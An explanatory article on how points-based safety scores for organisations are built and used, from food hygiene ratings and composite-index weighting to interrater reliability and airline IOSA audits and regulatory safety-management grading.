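# Points-based safety scoring of organisations, and whether published scores change their behaviour

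## What is a points-based safety score?

A points-based safety score is a rating of an organisation. A rater awards points for the items on a checklist and combines them by a stated rule, then usually converts the total into a category such as a letter grade, a star level or a colour. Local inspectors grade restaurants this way, and governments have graded hospitals. Private websites give airlines safety stars, and the airline industry runs its own audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). The AI Safety Index gives letter grades to companies that develop artificial intelligence.

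Scores of this kind exist because outsiders can rarely judge safety for themselves. A diner, for example, does not see the kitchen. Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that experience often does not help either, since a patient who leaves hospital worse off may be unable to tell whether the staff were at fault, and few people have open-heart surgery often enough to compare surgeons. A rater has more expertise and can pool the experience of many people. Early rating systems include the Chicago Board of Trade's wheat grades, set up in 1848, and John Moody's bond ratings, first issued in 1909. Grading how safely an organisation runs is harder than grading wheat, because the rater mostly sees habits, premises and paperwork, and has to infer from them how likely an accident is.

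### The parts of a score

The food hygiene ratings given to cafés and shops in England, Wales and Northern Ireland have most of the parts of a points-based safety score. English councils award them by following the Food Standards Agency's guidance, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2023). A council officer visits the business and scores how staff handle food, the condition of the premises, and how much confidence the officer has in the management's controls.

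Each of these is an *indicator*, a checklist item with a rule for how many points it earns. Points count against the business here, so a low score is good. For food handling, an officer gives 0 if staff have every necessary control against cross-contamination in place, 10 if the controls are adequate but staff sometimes lapse, and 25 if staff apply none of them. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a system in Los Angeles County where higher scores are better. Inspectors there use a 100-point checklist and take points off for rodent droppings, food served twice or unwashed hands.

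A *weight* is the share of the total score that an indicator, or a group of indicators, can contribute. In the British scheme, the maximum points for each category determine its weight. Handling and premises can each receive up to 25 points and management up to 30, for a total of 80, so management has a weight of 37.5%.

A *band* is a named category that covers a range of scores. The hygiene scheme has six bands. Each one limits the total score, and all but the bottom band also limit the worst single score.

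| Rating | Description | Total points | Worst score allowed on any one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very good | 0–15 | 5 |
| 4 | Good | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | Generally satisfactory | 25–30 | 10 |
| 2 | Improvement necessary | 35–40 | 15 |
| 1 | Major improvement necessary | 45–50 | 20 |
| 0 | Urgent improvement necessary | Over 50 | No limit |

The last column is a *floor*, the minimum standard an organisation must meet on one item or area, whatever its total. Points count against a business in this scheme, so the floor is written as a maximum score. A business with scores of 5, 5 and 20 has a total of 30, which would earn a 3, but the 20 lowers its rating to 1. The management scale jumps from 10 to 20 and then to 30, so a kitchen with perfect marks for handling and premises still gets a 1 if its management scores 20, the first step below "generally satisfactory", and a 0 if it scores 30. Without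 a floor, a good score in one area can offset a bad score in another, even though good premises do not make undercooked chicken any safer.

The *rater* is the body that sets the checklist and issues the score. In the simplest case one body does both, such as a consumer magazine that designs its own test and prints the results. In food hygiene, a national agency writes the guidance, and councils visit and score the businesses. To keep a 4 in one town comparable with a 4 in another, the agency signs the same agreement with every participating English council, and as a last resort it can stop a council from using the scheme's brand.

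*Verification* means that someone other than the scored organisation checks that the evidence behind the score is true. For a café, the officer does this during the visit. The guidance forbids councils from giving or changing a rating based on documents alone, or on the business's self-assessment.

A score's *validity* is the degree to which it tracks actual safety. If kitchens rated 5 made as many customers ill as kitchens rated 2, the rating would have no validity, even if officers had inspected every kitchen honestly. Validity also depends on what the rater claims to measure. The British government's page *Food hygiene ratings* warns that the rating is not a guide to food quality, so a bland meal at a café rated 5 is not evidence against the rating's validity.

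Two further terms describe ways a score can mislead. A *selection effect* is a difference between a scheme's members and non-members that existed before the members joined. People who belong to a gym are probably fitter than people who do not, but some of them were fitter before they joined, so comparing the two groups overstates the gym's effect. *Gaming* is raising a score without making the organisation safer. A café is gaming if it scrubs its kitchen only in the week when it expects the inspector. A manufacturer that has to publish its releases of listed toxic chemicals is also gaming if it switches to an unlisted one that may be worse, a possibility that Fung and colleagues raise.

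### Four choices that distinguish schemes

A rater may get its evidence from the organisation itself, from an inspector or auditor who collects it on site, or from public documents. Car makers, for example, measure fuel economy and report the figures to the US Environmental Protection Agency, while *U.S. News & World Report* can use public documents to rank colleges without their help. A rater that relies on an organisation's own data needs that organisation's consent. Dranove and Jin give the example of the Leapfrog Group, which can rate only the American hospitals that take part. A rater that uses public documents doesn't need consent, but those documents contain only what organisations chose or were required to publish.

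Joining a scheme may be voluntary or compulsory, but the distinction is not always clear. In England, councils choose whether to join the hygiene scheme. Once a council has joined, its officers rate the businesses within the scheme's scope without needing the owners' consent, and each owner decides only whether to display the sticker. In Northern Ireland, the law requires a sticker at or near every customer entrance, according to the business-advice page *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*. Elsewhere, a scheme can be formally optional but hard to refuse. For example, many American insurers will not pay for treatment at a hospital that lacks the industry's own credential. Voluntary members often pay a fee to cover the rater's costs, which gives the rater some reason not to upset them.

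Scores also differ in whether they are published. The Food Standards Agency puts hygiene ratings online, while other raters send the result only to the organisation's managers. Because publication can harm a business, the hygiene scheme allows an owner to appeal within 21 days, have a reply published beside the rating, and ask for a new visit after making improvements.

The last choice is what happens after a bad result. In food hygiene, the consequences grow with the points. A business on 10 can expect a letter identifying the problems, one on 15 is likely to get a formal warning, and at the top of the scale officers consider prohibition procedures if the risk is imminent. England's health service went further with the star ratings it gave hospitals in the early 2000s. Chief executives of hospitals with no stars risked being sacked (Bevan and Fasolo, 2013, *Models of governance of public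 services*). A magazine's ranking carries no penalty, so any consequences depend on what its readers do.

### Certificates, licences and product tests

An outside body issues a certificate after an assessment, as it does a score, but a certificate has no gradations. *What is certification?* (2021), by the IAF, an international accreditation body that closed in January 2026, repeats the ISO/IEC 17000 definition of certification as a "third-party attestation". The same standard, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, defines an attestation as a statement that an organisation or product has demonstrably met specified requirements. A certificate therefore does not distinguish a firm far above the requirements from one that barely meets them, and it gives neither firm a reason to improve once it has passed. A score with fine enough bands can show the difference between the two firms and give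 them a reason to keep improving.

A licence is permission to operate, usually issued by a government. Dranove and Jin note that it tends to depend on inputs such as training and staffing. The most important difference from a score is that those who fall short cannot legally operate. A surgeon needs a licence to practise, but a restaurant with a poor grade can stay open unless an official uses some other power to close it. Licences and scores are often used together, so that the worst providers are excluded and the public can compare those that remain.

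A product test rates a product rather than the company that makes it. The American government's star rating for a car model's resistance to rolling over, for example, does not cover how the company runs its factories, handles complaints or decides on a recall. A tester can also repeat the test on the same model and get much the same result. Nobody can put an airline or a hospital through a trial accident, so organisational scores rely heavily on indirect indicators, and their validity needs separate proof.

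### Routes from a score to a change in behaviour

Publication makes an organisation safer only if several people act in turn. Fung and colleagues describe a cycle of six steps: a disclosure system exists; it produces new information; the intended users notice the information and weigh it; they act on it; the organisation notices what they did and works out why; and it responds. The process stops if any step fails, and the response can also be perverse. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes two pathways in health care: outsiders use the measurements to choose between providers, and providers use them to change their own work, which can happen even if nobody switches provider.

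The Food Standards Agency wants diners to choose better kitchens and thereby push the others to improve. *Reputations count* (Bevan, Evans and Nuti, 2018) lists what this assumes for patients: they must know that providers differ, have access to the information, be able to interpret it, and act on it. They also need somewhere else to go, which a patient in an emergency may not have. People must also see the score when and where they choose. Diners can see a grade in a restaurant window, but a hospital's safety rating is not displayed in the doctor's office where the patient decides. Managers must then notice the lost trade, attribute it to the score rather than to a rival's advertising, and be able to respond. A car maker with a design cycle of three or four years cannot do so quickly. However, managers often act on the reaction they expect, so a score can work even if no customers leave,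 as long as managers believe they would.

Business partners are fewer and better informed. A supermarket that buys from a food factory can read the full audit report and drop the factory. But it will drop the factory only if the factory's failure would harm the supermarket and another supplier can take over at a tolerable price. Partners may also require only a minimum band, and their pressure on the factory to improve then ends once it reaches that band.

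A liability insurer has reason to charge a badly scored organisation more if the score predicts claims better than the information the insurer already has, so influence through insurers depends on the score's validity more than most other routes do. The insurer must also be free to vary its prices or refuse cover, and the difference in premium must be large enough to pay for fixing the problem. Health insurers can take the cruder step of declining to send patients to a hospital or to pay for their care there.

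Investors will care about a safety score to the extent that an accident would cost the company money. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders who cannot sue, a poor score may not lower the share price. Investors can influence an organisation only if it needs their money or its managers' pay or jobs depend on the share price. A charity hospital, for example, has no shareholders who could press it to improve its score.

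A regulator can act on a score without waiting for a market to respond. Under East Devon District Council's *Scoring system*, for example, a food business's points help to determine how often inspectors return. This requires a regulator with legal powers and enough staff to use them, and managers who expect to be penalised. The regulator must also trust the score, which is difficult if a private body issued it on evidence that nobody had checked.

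Staff can leave a badly scored employer, refuse to join it, or press for changes from inside. Leaving works only if they can find comparable jobs and the organisation struggles to replace them. Staff who press for changes need managers who have to listen, whether because of a union, a skills shortage or the embarrassment of a public complaint. Employees may also know more about the organisation's safety than the rater does, in which case they learn little from the score, although they may still be able to cite it.

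Rivalry with peers can motivate managers even when no customers switch, since they may still hate to see their hospital come last. Bevan and Fasolo take four conditions for this from the work of Judith Hibbard and colleagues: the rater must rank the organisations, publish the ranking widely, make it easy for the public to understand, and follow it with reports that show who has improved. Managers must also see the others on the list as their equals and the measure as fair. If nearly every organisation reaches the top band, they have little to compete over. This limits the effect of rivalry in food hygiene, where the agency intends every business to be able to earn a 5.

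Finally, managers may learn of a fault that they had missed. This can happen without publication, and it suits what Bevan and Fasolo describe as the altruism model, in which people already want to do well and lack only information or resources. Customers can use a single figure on a door, but managers need more detail to know what to repair, so councils have to give a business its scores on all three items in writing, with reasons and, if it missed the top rating, the actions that the law requires. The organisation must then have the skill and money to act, and Berwick and colleagues found those lacking in much of health care. This route also does not fix faults that managers already knew about and had decided to accept.

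## How do points, weights and bands produce a rating?

To build a score, a rater chooses indicators, writes a scoring rule for each one, sets weights, combines the points, and divides the range of possible totals into bands. Statisticians call the combined total a composite index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* covers governments' use of the same method to compare countries on matters such as competitiveness. Mazziotta (2024) adds further steps, including a test of how much the result depends on the rater's choices. A rater that skips this test may not notice that a small change in the weights would turn a green rating into an amber one.

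### Indicators and scoring rules

An organisation can neglect anything the rater leaves off the checklist without lowering its score. Researchers at the University of Michigan took unusual care to avoid such gaps when they built a "universal" audit of workplace safety management. They reviewed 13 published standards and guidance documents, picked four that they thought covered the content of all 13, and split those four into single clauses. They reorganised the clauses into 27 elements, with 486 criteria for an auditor to check. Bigelow and Robson (2005), in *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*, reviewed the research on eleven audits and found strong evidence of complete coverage only for this one and an earlier tool from the same university. Robson, Macdonald and colleagues (2010), in *Something might be missing from occupational health and safety audits*, compared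 five other audits with a Canadian safety-management standard and found that they covered 74% of its content, some of it only partly.

A scoring rule can be a yes-or-no question or a graded scale. The American workplace-safety regulator once had an audit of 15 items, each with five described levels, which researchers later adapted into 91 yes-or-no items. A yes-or-no question leaves less to the auditor's judgement, but it may give the same mark to a hazard-reporting system that staff use every day and to one that exists only on paper. A graded judgement of how well a safety process works, known as a maturity assessment, can separate the two. It needs a clear description of each level, since auditors may otherwise grade the same process differently.

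The rater must also put all the indicators on a common scale before adding them, because indicators such as an injury rate and a percentage of trained staff have different units. One common method gives 0 points to a chosen worst value, 100 to a chosen best value, and points in proportion between them. The score therefore depends on the chosen end points. An operator that has trained 80% of its staff gets 80 points on a scale from 0% to 100%, but only 50 on a scale from 60% to 100%.

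### Combining the points

Most schemes add the points up. If x₁ to xₙ are an organisation's scores in n areas, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which sum to 1, the total is the weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Two invented operators, A and B, have scores from 0 to 100 in four areas. A scores very well in most areas but poorly in hazard reporting, while B scores fairly well in all four. The table gives two possible sets of weights, one favouring operations and the other hazard reporting.

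| Area | A | B | Operations-heavy weights | Reporting-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 90 | 70 | 40% | 20% |
| Maintenance | 80 | 70 | 30% | 20% |
| Hazard reporting | 30 | 80 | 20% | 50% |
| Records | 100 | 70 | 10% | 10% |

The bands are red below 60, amber from 60 to 74, and green from 75. With the operations-heavy weights, A's total is 36 + 24 + 6 + 10 = 76, which is green, and B's is 28 + 21 + 16 + 7 = 72, which is amber. If the weights change to the reporting-heavy set and both operators work exactly as before, A drops to red with 18 + 16 + 15 + 10 = 59, and B rises to green with 14 + 14 + 40 + 7 = 75.

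A smaller change in the weights can also alter the result. Starting from the operations-heavy weights, the rater could raise the weight on hazard reporting and shrink the other three in proportion. A would lose its green rating once hazard reporting counted for about 22% instead of 20%, and B would overtake A at about 26%. Few experts could confidently justify choosing 20% over 26%.

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how many points in one area make up for a lost point in another. With operations at 40% and hazard reporting at 20%, one extra point for operations makes up for two lost points for hazard reporting. A is 50 points behind B on hazard reporting, which lowers its total by 10 points relative to B, but its leads in the other three areas add 14. Offsetting is reasonable if strength in one area reduces the danger from weakness in another. For example, good maintenance might catch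 some of the faults that staff fail to report. But the formula also lets A's records offset its poor reporting, even though keeping perfect records would not catch any of those faults.

Several rules limit this offsetting. The simplest is a floor, like the one in the British food hygiene scheme. If the rater bars any operator that scores below 50 in any area from a green rating, A cannot be green under either set of weights. Another rule counts only the lowest area score, on the reasoning that an organisation is only as safe as its weakest area. A third, the weighted geometric mean, raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a very low score reduces the overall score more than it would in a sum.

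| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, operations-heavy | 76, green | 72, amber |
| Weighted sum, reporting-heavy | 59, red | 75, green |
| Operations-heavy, with a floor of 50 | 76, but amber | 72, amber |
| Reporting-heavy, with a floor of 50 | 59, red | 75, green |
| Geometric mean, operations-heavy | 70, amber | 72, amber |
| Lowest area only | 30, red | 70, amber |

These rules have drawbacks. If only the lowest area counts, A could let its maintenance slide from 80 to 30 without losing a point. A floor avoids that, because the other areas still count towards the total, but it makes the rating depend heavily on one score. If the floor for hazard reporting is 50, an operator with 49 misses green by a single point, so that score has to be measured more carefully than the rest of the checklist. Raters also set floors at very different levels. The International Safety Rating System,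 a commercial audit, required at least 90% in every element for its top award of five stars.

The last step is to group the totals into bands, which are easier to read but lose information. An operator that improves from 76 to 95 stays green, while one that improves from 74 to 75 changes colour. The colours also don't show how much less likely an accident is at a green operator than at an amber one. MANAGER, a 1980s audit for chemical plants, instead rated each plant's risk with a factor, where 1.0 was an average plant, 0.1 was ten times better and 100 was a hundred times worse. According to Bigelow and Robson, about 30 audits produced factors between 0.5 and 8. Such a factor can be tested, but they found only two studies of whether it was right, both largely descriptive.

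### Where the weights come from

Many raters rely on expert judgement to set weights. CHASE, a British group of audits, for example, based its weights on how important each element was in regulations and how much risk a hazard posed if uncontrolled. This assumes that experts and lawmakers know which failures lead to accidents and will not favour things that are easy to document. Critics of the mining version of the International Safety Rating System pointed out that it gave 260 points for setting standards and procedures, but only 40 for observed compliance with the rules. Bigelow and Robson report that some specialists worry that poor weights can hide serious problems or exaggerate minor ones.

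Raters can also derive weights from accident data, giving the most weight to the areas that best separate organisations with many accidents from those with few. The designers of an American audit published in 1970 claimed to have done something similar, but said only that they had analysed "past occurrences" in depth. The method works only if there are enough accidents to analyse, investigators found the real causes, and future accidents resemble past ones. It suits cuts and falls in factories better than explosions or plane crashes, which are too rare to be good evidence about any one organisation. If raters use minor injuries instead, they may reward a chemical plant for preventing cut hands rather than explosions.

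Using equal weights is still a judgement that every area matters equally, and it makes the result depend on how the rater divides up the checklist. The AI Safety Index, for example, does not weight its criteria, whereas SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates AI developers, does. With equal weights on the four areas, A gets 75 and is green, while B gets 72.5 and is amber. If the rater splits hazard reporting into two items, and each operator gets its old hazard-reporting score on both, A falls to 66 and B rises to 74. The split doubles the points available for hazard reporting relative to each other area, although nobody decided that it should matter more.

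Whatever the method, an area's weight can differ from its actual influence on the ranking. If records have a 10% weight and every operator scores close to 100 for them, they add about 10 points to every total and barely affect the ranking. An area where scores vary widely can decide the ranking even with a modest weight.

### Errors at the edge of a band

The example has so far assumed that auditors score each area correctly. If a total can be wrong by 4 points in either direction, each of the four weighted sums could land in a different band. With the operations-heavy weights, A's 76 could come out as 72 and B's 72 as 76, so the operators would swap colours. With the reporting-heavy weights, A's 59 could come out as 63 and B's 75 as 71, which would make both amber.

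An error in one area changes the total by less than the error itself, because the formula multiplies it by the area's weight. If an auditor marks A's records 4 points too low, its total falls by only 0.4. The same mistake on operations lowers the total by 1.6, which takes A from 76 to 74.4 and out of green. Errors in several areas partly cancel if they are independent. If the error in each area has a standard deviation of 4 points, the error in the operations-heavy total has a standard deviation of 4 × √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 2.2. Errors don't cancel if the auditor is consistently strict or lenient, so marking every area 4 points too low or too high shifts the total by the full 4.

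The risk of a wrong colour depends heavily on how close an organisation's score is to the edge of a band. If errors in the total follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, an organisation that deserves 76 has about a 40% chance of missing green. One that deserves 67, near the middle of amber, has about a 6% chance of getting the wrong colour. Moving the edge just puts different organisations at risk. A rater can send a second auditor to organisations near an edge, or publish the total and its margin of error beside the colour.

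### Do two auditors give the same score?

Researchers measure agreement between scorers, or *interrater reliability*, by having two people score the same organisation separately. The plain percentage of matching answers can mislead, because some answers match by luck. If two inspectors each pass 90% of kitchens at random, they will agree on 82% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

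κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the kitchen example, inspectors who agreed on 91% of kitchens would have a kappa of only 0.5. For graded scales, researchers use a weighted kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

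Bigelow and Robson's review includes a 2003 test by Dyjack and colleagues of the "universal" audit. Two auditors scored four workplaces on 102 criteria, from 0 for "absence" to 5 for "state of the art". Both had doctorates and more than 15 years' experience, and both had helped to design the audit, so they should have agreed about as well as any two auditors could. But their weighted kappas were only 0.12 to 0.28. Their average scores for the four sites differed by 0.07, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.47, and the largest of these gaps is about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If the true score lay halfway between theirs, each auditor was off by nearly 5 points, so the 4-point error in the example is quite realistic. In individual sections of the audit they differed by up to 1.1, or 22 points out of 100, which would be a serious problem for any scheme with a floor.

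The test was small, and some of its conditions probably reduced agreement between the auditors. They had only one day at each site, found the six-point scale awkward, and could not discuss their findings with each other as auditors normally would. Discussion would presumably have brought their scores closer together, but would not necessarily have made them more accurate.

Assessors' training and background also affect how closely their scores agree. Kuusisto (2000), in *Safety management systems*, compared his own scores with other people's, using a slightly modified version of the 1970 American audit. His weighted kappas ran from −0.03 to 0.46 with local company evaluators at six American workplaces, and from 0.36 to 0.83 with his own safety students at three Finnish companies. He then designed a new audit and tried its final version at one company, where he agreed most with the managing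 director, who was also the safety manager, and least with the employees' safety representative. He concluded that the new audit was more reliable when untrained people used it, and the old one when experts did. Bigelow and Robson treat that comparison as preliminary because it rests on so few workplaces. Still, the results suggest that scores will be noisier in a scheme that lets companies score themselves or uses auditors with mixed training.

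Good agreement would not prove that a score reflects safety. *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (2017) covers 1,240 firms in Ontario. The items within each part of an audit were highly consistent with one another, but the researchers could not establish that the scores predicted later injury claims.

### Why raters of the same firm disagree

The auditors in these tests shared a checklist, but separate raters usually write their own. The best evidence on how much raters disagree comes from ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance for investors. These are not safety scores, but they include items on workplace and product safety, and raters build them in the same way. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 firms in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged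 from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Agreement was lowest on governance, which covers how a company is run, with an average correlation of 0.30.

The researchers obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, corruption, and health and safety. For each firm, they averaged a rater's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best turned these category scores into the rater's published ratings. The weighted scores reproduced between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, so the researchers could split the gap between any two raters into three parts.

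*Scope* is the part of the gap that comes from categories only one rater covers. One might count lobbying while the other ignores it. *Measurement* is the gap that remains in the shared categories when both raters' scores get identical weights. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases. *Weight* is the rest of the gap, and reflects different views of how much each shared category matters. On average across all pairs of raters, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

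How much of the raters' disagreement comes from scope, measurement or weight depends on the method used to split it. When Berg and colleagues used a regression-based alternative, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little. Measurement disagreements include mistakes about facts, but they can also arise because two raters chose different evidence for the same broad category. But even on matters of public record, such as whether a firm belongs to the UN Global Compact, the raters' scores did not always correlate highly.

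Changing the weights reversed the result for A and B, although weight accounts for only a small share of the disagreement in the study. One reason is that weights matter most when an organisation is much better in some areas than in others. Depending on the weights, A could score anywhere from 30 to 100, while B would always score between 70 and 80. The example also used a far larger change in weights than many raters would disagree about. In addition, a rater who leaves out a category in effect gives it a weight of zero, so some of what the study counts as scope is also a disagreement about importance.

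Raters also tended to give a firm similar marks across categories, a pattern known as the halo effect. Adding each rater's general view of each firm to the statistical model explained a further 15 to 16% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that raters assign analysts to firms rather than to topics, so an analyst who likes a company may mark it generously throughout. Another is that some raters won't give a good mark on any question the firm left unanswered. In a safety score, errors in different areas may well all raise or all lower the result instead of cancelling out. Having one person score hazard reporting at every operator, and another score maintenance, might reduce the problem.

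If these findings carry over to safety, raters would gain more by agreeing on what to cover and what counts as evidence for each item than by arguing about weights. However, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against full standardisation. They say that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, and that fixing a single standard now would lock in an imperfect measure, leave it open to manipulation by firms and discourage research into better ones.

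## How are airlines scored, and who checks the result?

Several raters score the same airlines, using different checklists, evidence and score bands. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, audits how airlines operate. Government regulators grade airlines' safety management and use the results to plan inspections. A private website, AirlineRatings, gives airlines up to seven stars, and commercial firms rate charter jet operators.

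### IOSA: the industry's own audit

An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights needs some assurance that the partner is safe. Before IATA introduced IOSA in 2003, airlines audited one another without a consistent standard, according to the reference article *IATA Operational Safety Audit*. Now an airline's partners can all read the same IOSA report instead of each sending a team. IATA credits IOSA with saving more than 6,400 audits between airlines. According to an IATA fact sheet (2026), IATA has required its members to be on the IOSA registry since 2006, and by May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, including 94 that were not IATA members.

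The indicators are 916 standards covering management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security. For each standard, auditors check whether the airline has documented the required practice and whether staff follow it, then record conformity or nonconformity. Most of the technical content comes from IATA's own publications and from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), a standard that draws on both American and European regulations uses the less strict requirement, so an airline can meet the standard and still fall short of the stricter regulation.

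IOSA registration has no weights and no total. An airline joins the registry only after it has corrected every failure that auditors recorded as a finding, so in effect every standard has its own minimum. An airline that had two findings and one that had fifty look the same in the registry once both have corrected them, so in that respect registration is more like a certificate than a points-based score.

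Registration lasts 24 months. At renewal, an airline that hasn't corrected its new findings by the expiry date normally leaves the registry. IATA can give it up to 120 more days in extenuating circumstances, or accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days. First-time applicants cannot use temporary fixes.

### From ticking every standard to risk-based audits

IOSA auditors used to check every applicable standard at every audit. IATA began moving to risk-based audits in 2022 and finished in 2024. It now gives each standard a high, medium or low priority for the whole industry. Before a renewal audit, it adjusts these priorities based on the airline's operations, recent safety events and past audit results. If more aircraft are running off runways worldwide, for example, auditors examine the related standards in depth. If an airline has met a less critical standard at several audits in a row,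 auditors may check it less often.

IATA shows the priorities only to the auditors, which makes it harder for an airline to prepare only the items they will check. But an airline's practice can still slip on a standard that auditors have left for a later audit. Airlines have to monitor their own conformity in the meantime through internal audits.

IATA carried out 229 risk-based audits in 2025, about half the number of airlines on the registry, as expected with renewals every two years. On average, these audits found twice as many nonconformities as conventional audits while covering fewer standards, so the number found per standard checked was more than twice as high.

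The higher total means that either the new auditors looked harder or the audits differed in some other way, such as the airlines or years they covered. Better targeting alone can't explain it, because conventional auditors checked all the standards, including the high-priority ones, and should have found at least as many problems if they had worked as thoroughly. IATA gives the ratio without the counts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. When trial audits also produced extra findings, IATA's *Risk-based IOSA FAQs* (2023) attributed them to better audit methods and not necessarily to worse practice at the airlines. If the same is true of the 2025 audits, conventional auditors had missed many nonconformities, and airlines had renewed their registration without correcting them.

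### Maturity levels

Risk-based audits also include a maturity assessment, which rates the airline's main safety systems, such as crew training and flight data analysis, as Low, Basic, Established, Mature or Leading. IATA's *IOSA Risk-based Approach* gives the example of a standard on familiarisation training for pilots. The airline would get a tick or no tick in a conventional audit, but in the maturity assessment it gets 2.7, which is "Established".

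An airline can pass IOSA and stay on the registry at any maturity level. The maturity result appears only in the confidential audit report. IATA suggested in 2023 that airlines with high maturity might eventually go longer between audits, but its 2024 manual kept the interval at 24 months for all airlines. Longer intervals for high maturity would give airlines a reason to improve their systems, but also to press auditors for a better mark.

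### Who audits the airlines, and who pays?

Outside audit firms used to carry out IOSA audits. IATA gradually took over, and since October 2024 it alone has conducted them, using auditors it recruits and approves. A candidate to audit flight operations needs an airline transport pilot's licence and five years as a pilot of larger aircraft within the last ten. IATA also asks for at least two years in a role such as flight operations management or pilot instruction, and experience of at least ten aviation audits. Auditors must then do at least three IOSA audits a year.

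The airline pays IATA the full cost of the audit, and work can't start without payment. The airline doesn't choose its auditors, but it can object to one of them without giving a reason. If it objects at least 90 days before the audit, IATA makes every effort to find a replacement. Auditors may not take part if they have a financial interest in the airline, if a close relative has ties to it, or if they have advised it in the past two years on matters that IOSA covers. IATA can declare an audit invalid if it discovers a conflict of interest.

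This gives an airline less influence over its auditors than if it hired them directly. IATA still depends on airlines in other ways. It represents the companies it audits, and a member that loses its registration also loses its membership. IATA also offers airlines training for the audit and software for assessing themselves against the IOSA checklists.

Experienced lead auditors, called evaluators, observe other auditors and assess their performance. Quality staff who work independently of the IOSA programme's management check selected reports for a supporting document behind each mark of conformity and factual evidence behind each nonconformity. This can catch a careless report, but not a lapse by the airline that the auditor never noticed. The programme also has ISO 9001 certification, which concerns the quality of its management rather than the accuracy of any one audit.

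Between audits, an airline must tell IATA about any accident or serious incident within 30 days, and IATA can order an extra audit. Anyone can look up an airline's status on the registry. The full audit report belongs to the airline, which must approve its release to anyone else. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and China use IOSA when they approve certain foreign airlines or their partnerships, although IATA does not intend it to replace government oversight.

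### How regulators grade safety management

Regulators require airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and training staff. A detailed manual is not evidence that an airline follows these procedures, so the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose core members are 18 aviation authorities, wrote a common tool for judging such systems, the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). Inspectors use it to grade each process on four ascending levels. The safety training examples below come from a version adapted by Oman's Civil Aviation Authority in *Safety Performance and Evaluation* (2024).

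| Level | Meaning | Example: safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has documented the process | There is a programme of initial and repeat training |
| Suitable | The process fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks | The content fits each audience and covers staff members' own safety duties |
| Operating | Staff use the process and it produces something | Competent trainers deliver the programme |
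| Effective | The process achieves its aim and improves safety | Managers evaluate the training and revise it after feedback |

An inspector can usually judge whether a process is "present" from documents alone, but needs records and conversations with staff to judge whether it is "operating". An unwritten process can't reach any level, even if staff carry it out well, because the group considers documentation necessary for consistent results. The top level, "effective", is the hardest to verify because it requires a positive effect on safety. An inspector can confirm that managers revise their training without knowing whether the revisions have prevented any accidents.

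Before approving an organisation, the regulator should make sure that every process is present and suitable. Once the system is running, inspectors should issue a finding if a process is not operating. A process that is operating but not effective still meets the minimum standard, and inspectors may suggest improvements but should not issue a finding.

SM ICG advises regulators not to turn the grades into a score, and warns that scoring could encourage behaviour that undermines a good safety culture. If a regulator scores them anyway, the group recommends giving disproportionately more points for "effective" and not setting a pass mark for the total. The extra points can favour an airline whose processes are uneven. Suppose one airline has four processes that are all operating, while another has two that are effective and two that are only suitable, which means they exist only on paper. With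 1, 2, 3 and 4 points for the four levels, both airlines get 12. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the first gets 16 and the second gets 20.

Oman's regulator does use a score, and it limits this kind of offsetting by setting a minimum for each component. Under its written guidance, inspectors can call a system effective only if they find at least 75% of the processes in every component effective. The safety promotion component has only three processes, so all three must be effective, because two out of three is 67%. Safety assurance has four, so three effective processes make exactly 75%. That is enough under the written guidance but not under the scoring form, which requires more than 75%.

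The airline first reports whether each process is present, suitable and operating, and inspectors then check its answers. Having a system that the inspectors judge effective helps the airline qualify for 24 months between inspections. To qualify, the airline must also show that it controls changes to its organisation, have no findings of the most serious kind, and complete its corrective actions on time.

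### Scores for countries, and national risk profiles

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its "effective implementation" percentage is the share of applicable audit questions on which a country's safety oversight is satisfactory. The questions cover eight areas: legislation, organisation, licensing, operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. A country's score gives some indication of how closely its government supervises airlines, but it can't be used to tell which airlines in that country are more careful.

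For organisations that provide air traffic services, the European Union uses a questionnaire on the "effectiveness of safety management". As in Oman, the organisation grades itself and a national authority then verifies the answers. This saves inspectors time, but they may search less carefully for problems the organisation has not mentioned.

Some regulators combine many kinds of evidence into a risk profile of each airline. The Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Risk Based Surveilliance (RBS) Procedure* (2024) has 47 indicators, each scored from 0 to 3 points, in five areas: safety management, organisation, technical matters, compliance and flight operations. Inspectors score about half of the indicators during audits and inspections, and scores for the rest come automatically from the state's safety database. The authority converts each area's points into a percentage and averages the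 five. In its worked example, an airline gets 20 of the 30 points for safety management, or 67%, and its overall safety performance is 46%.

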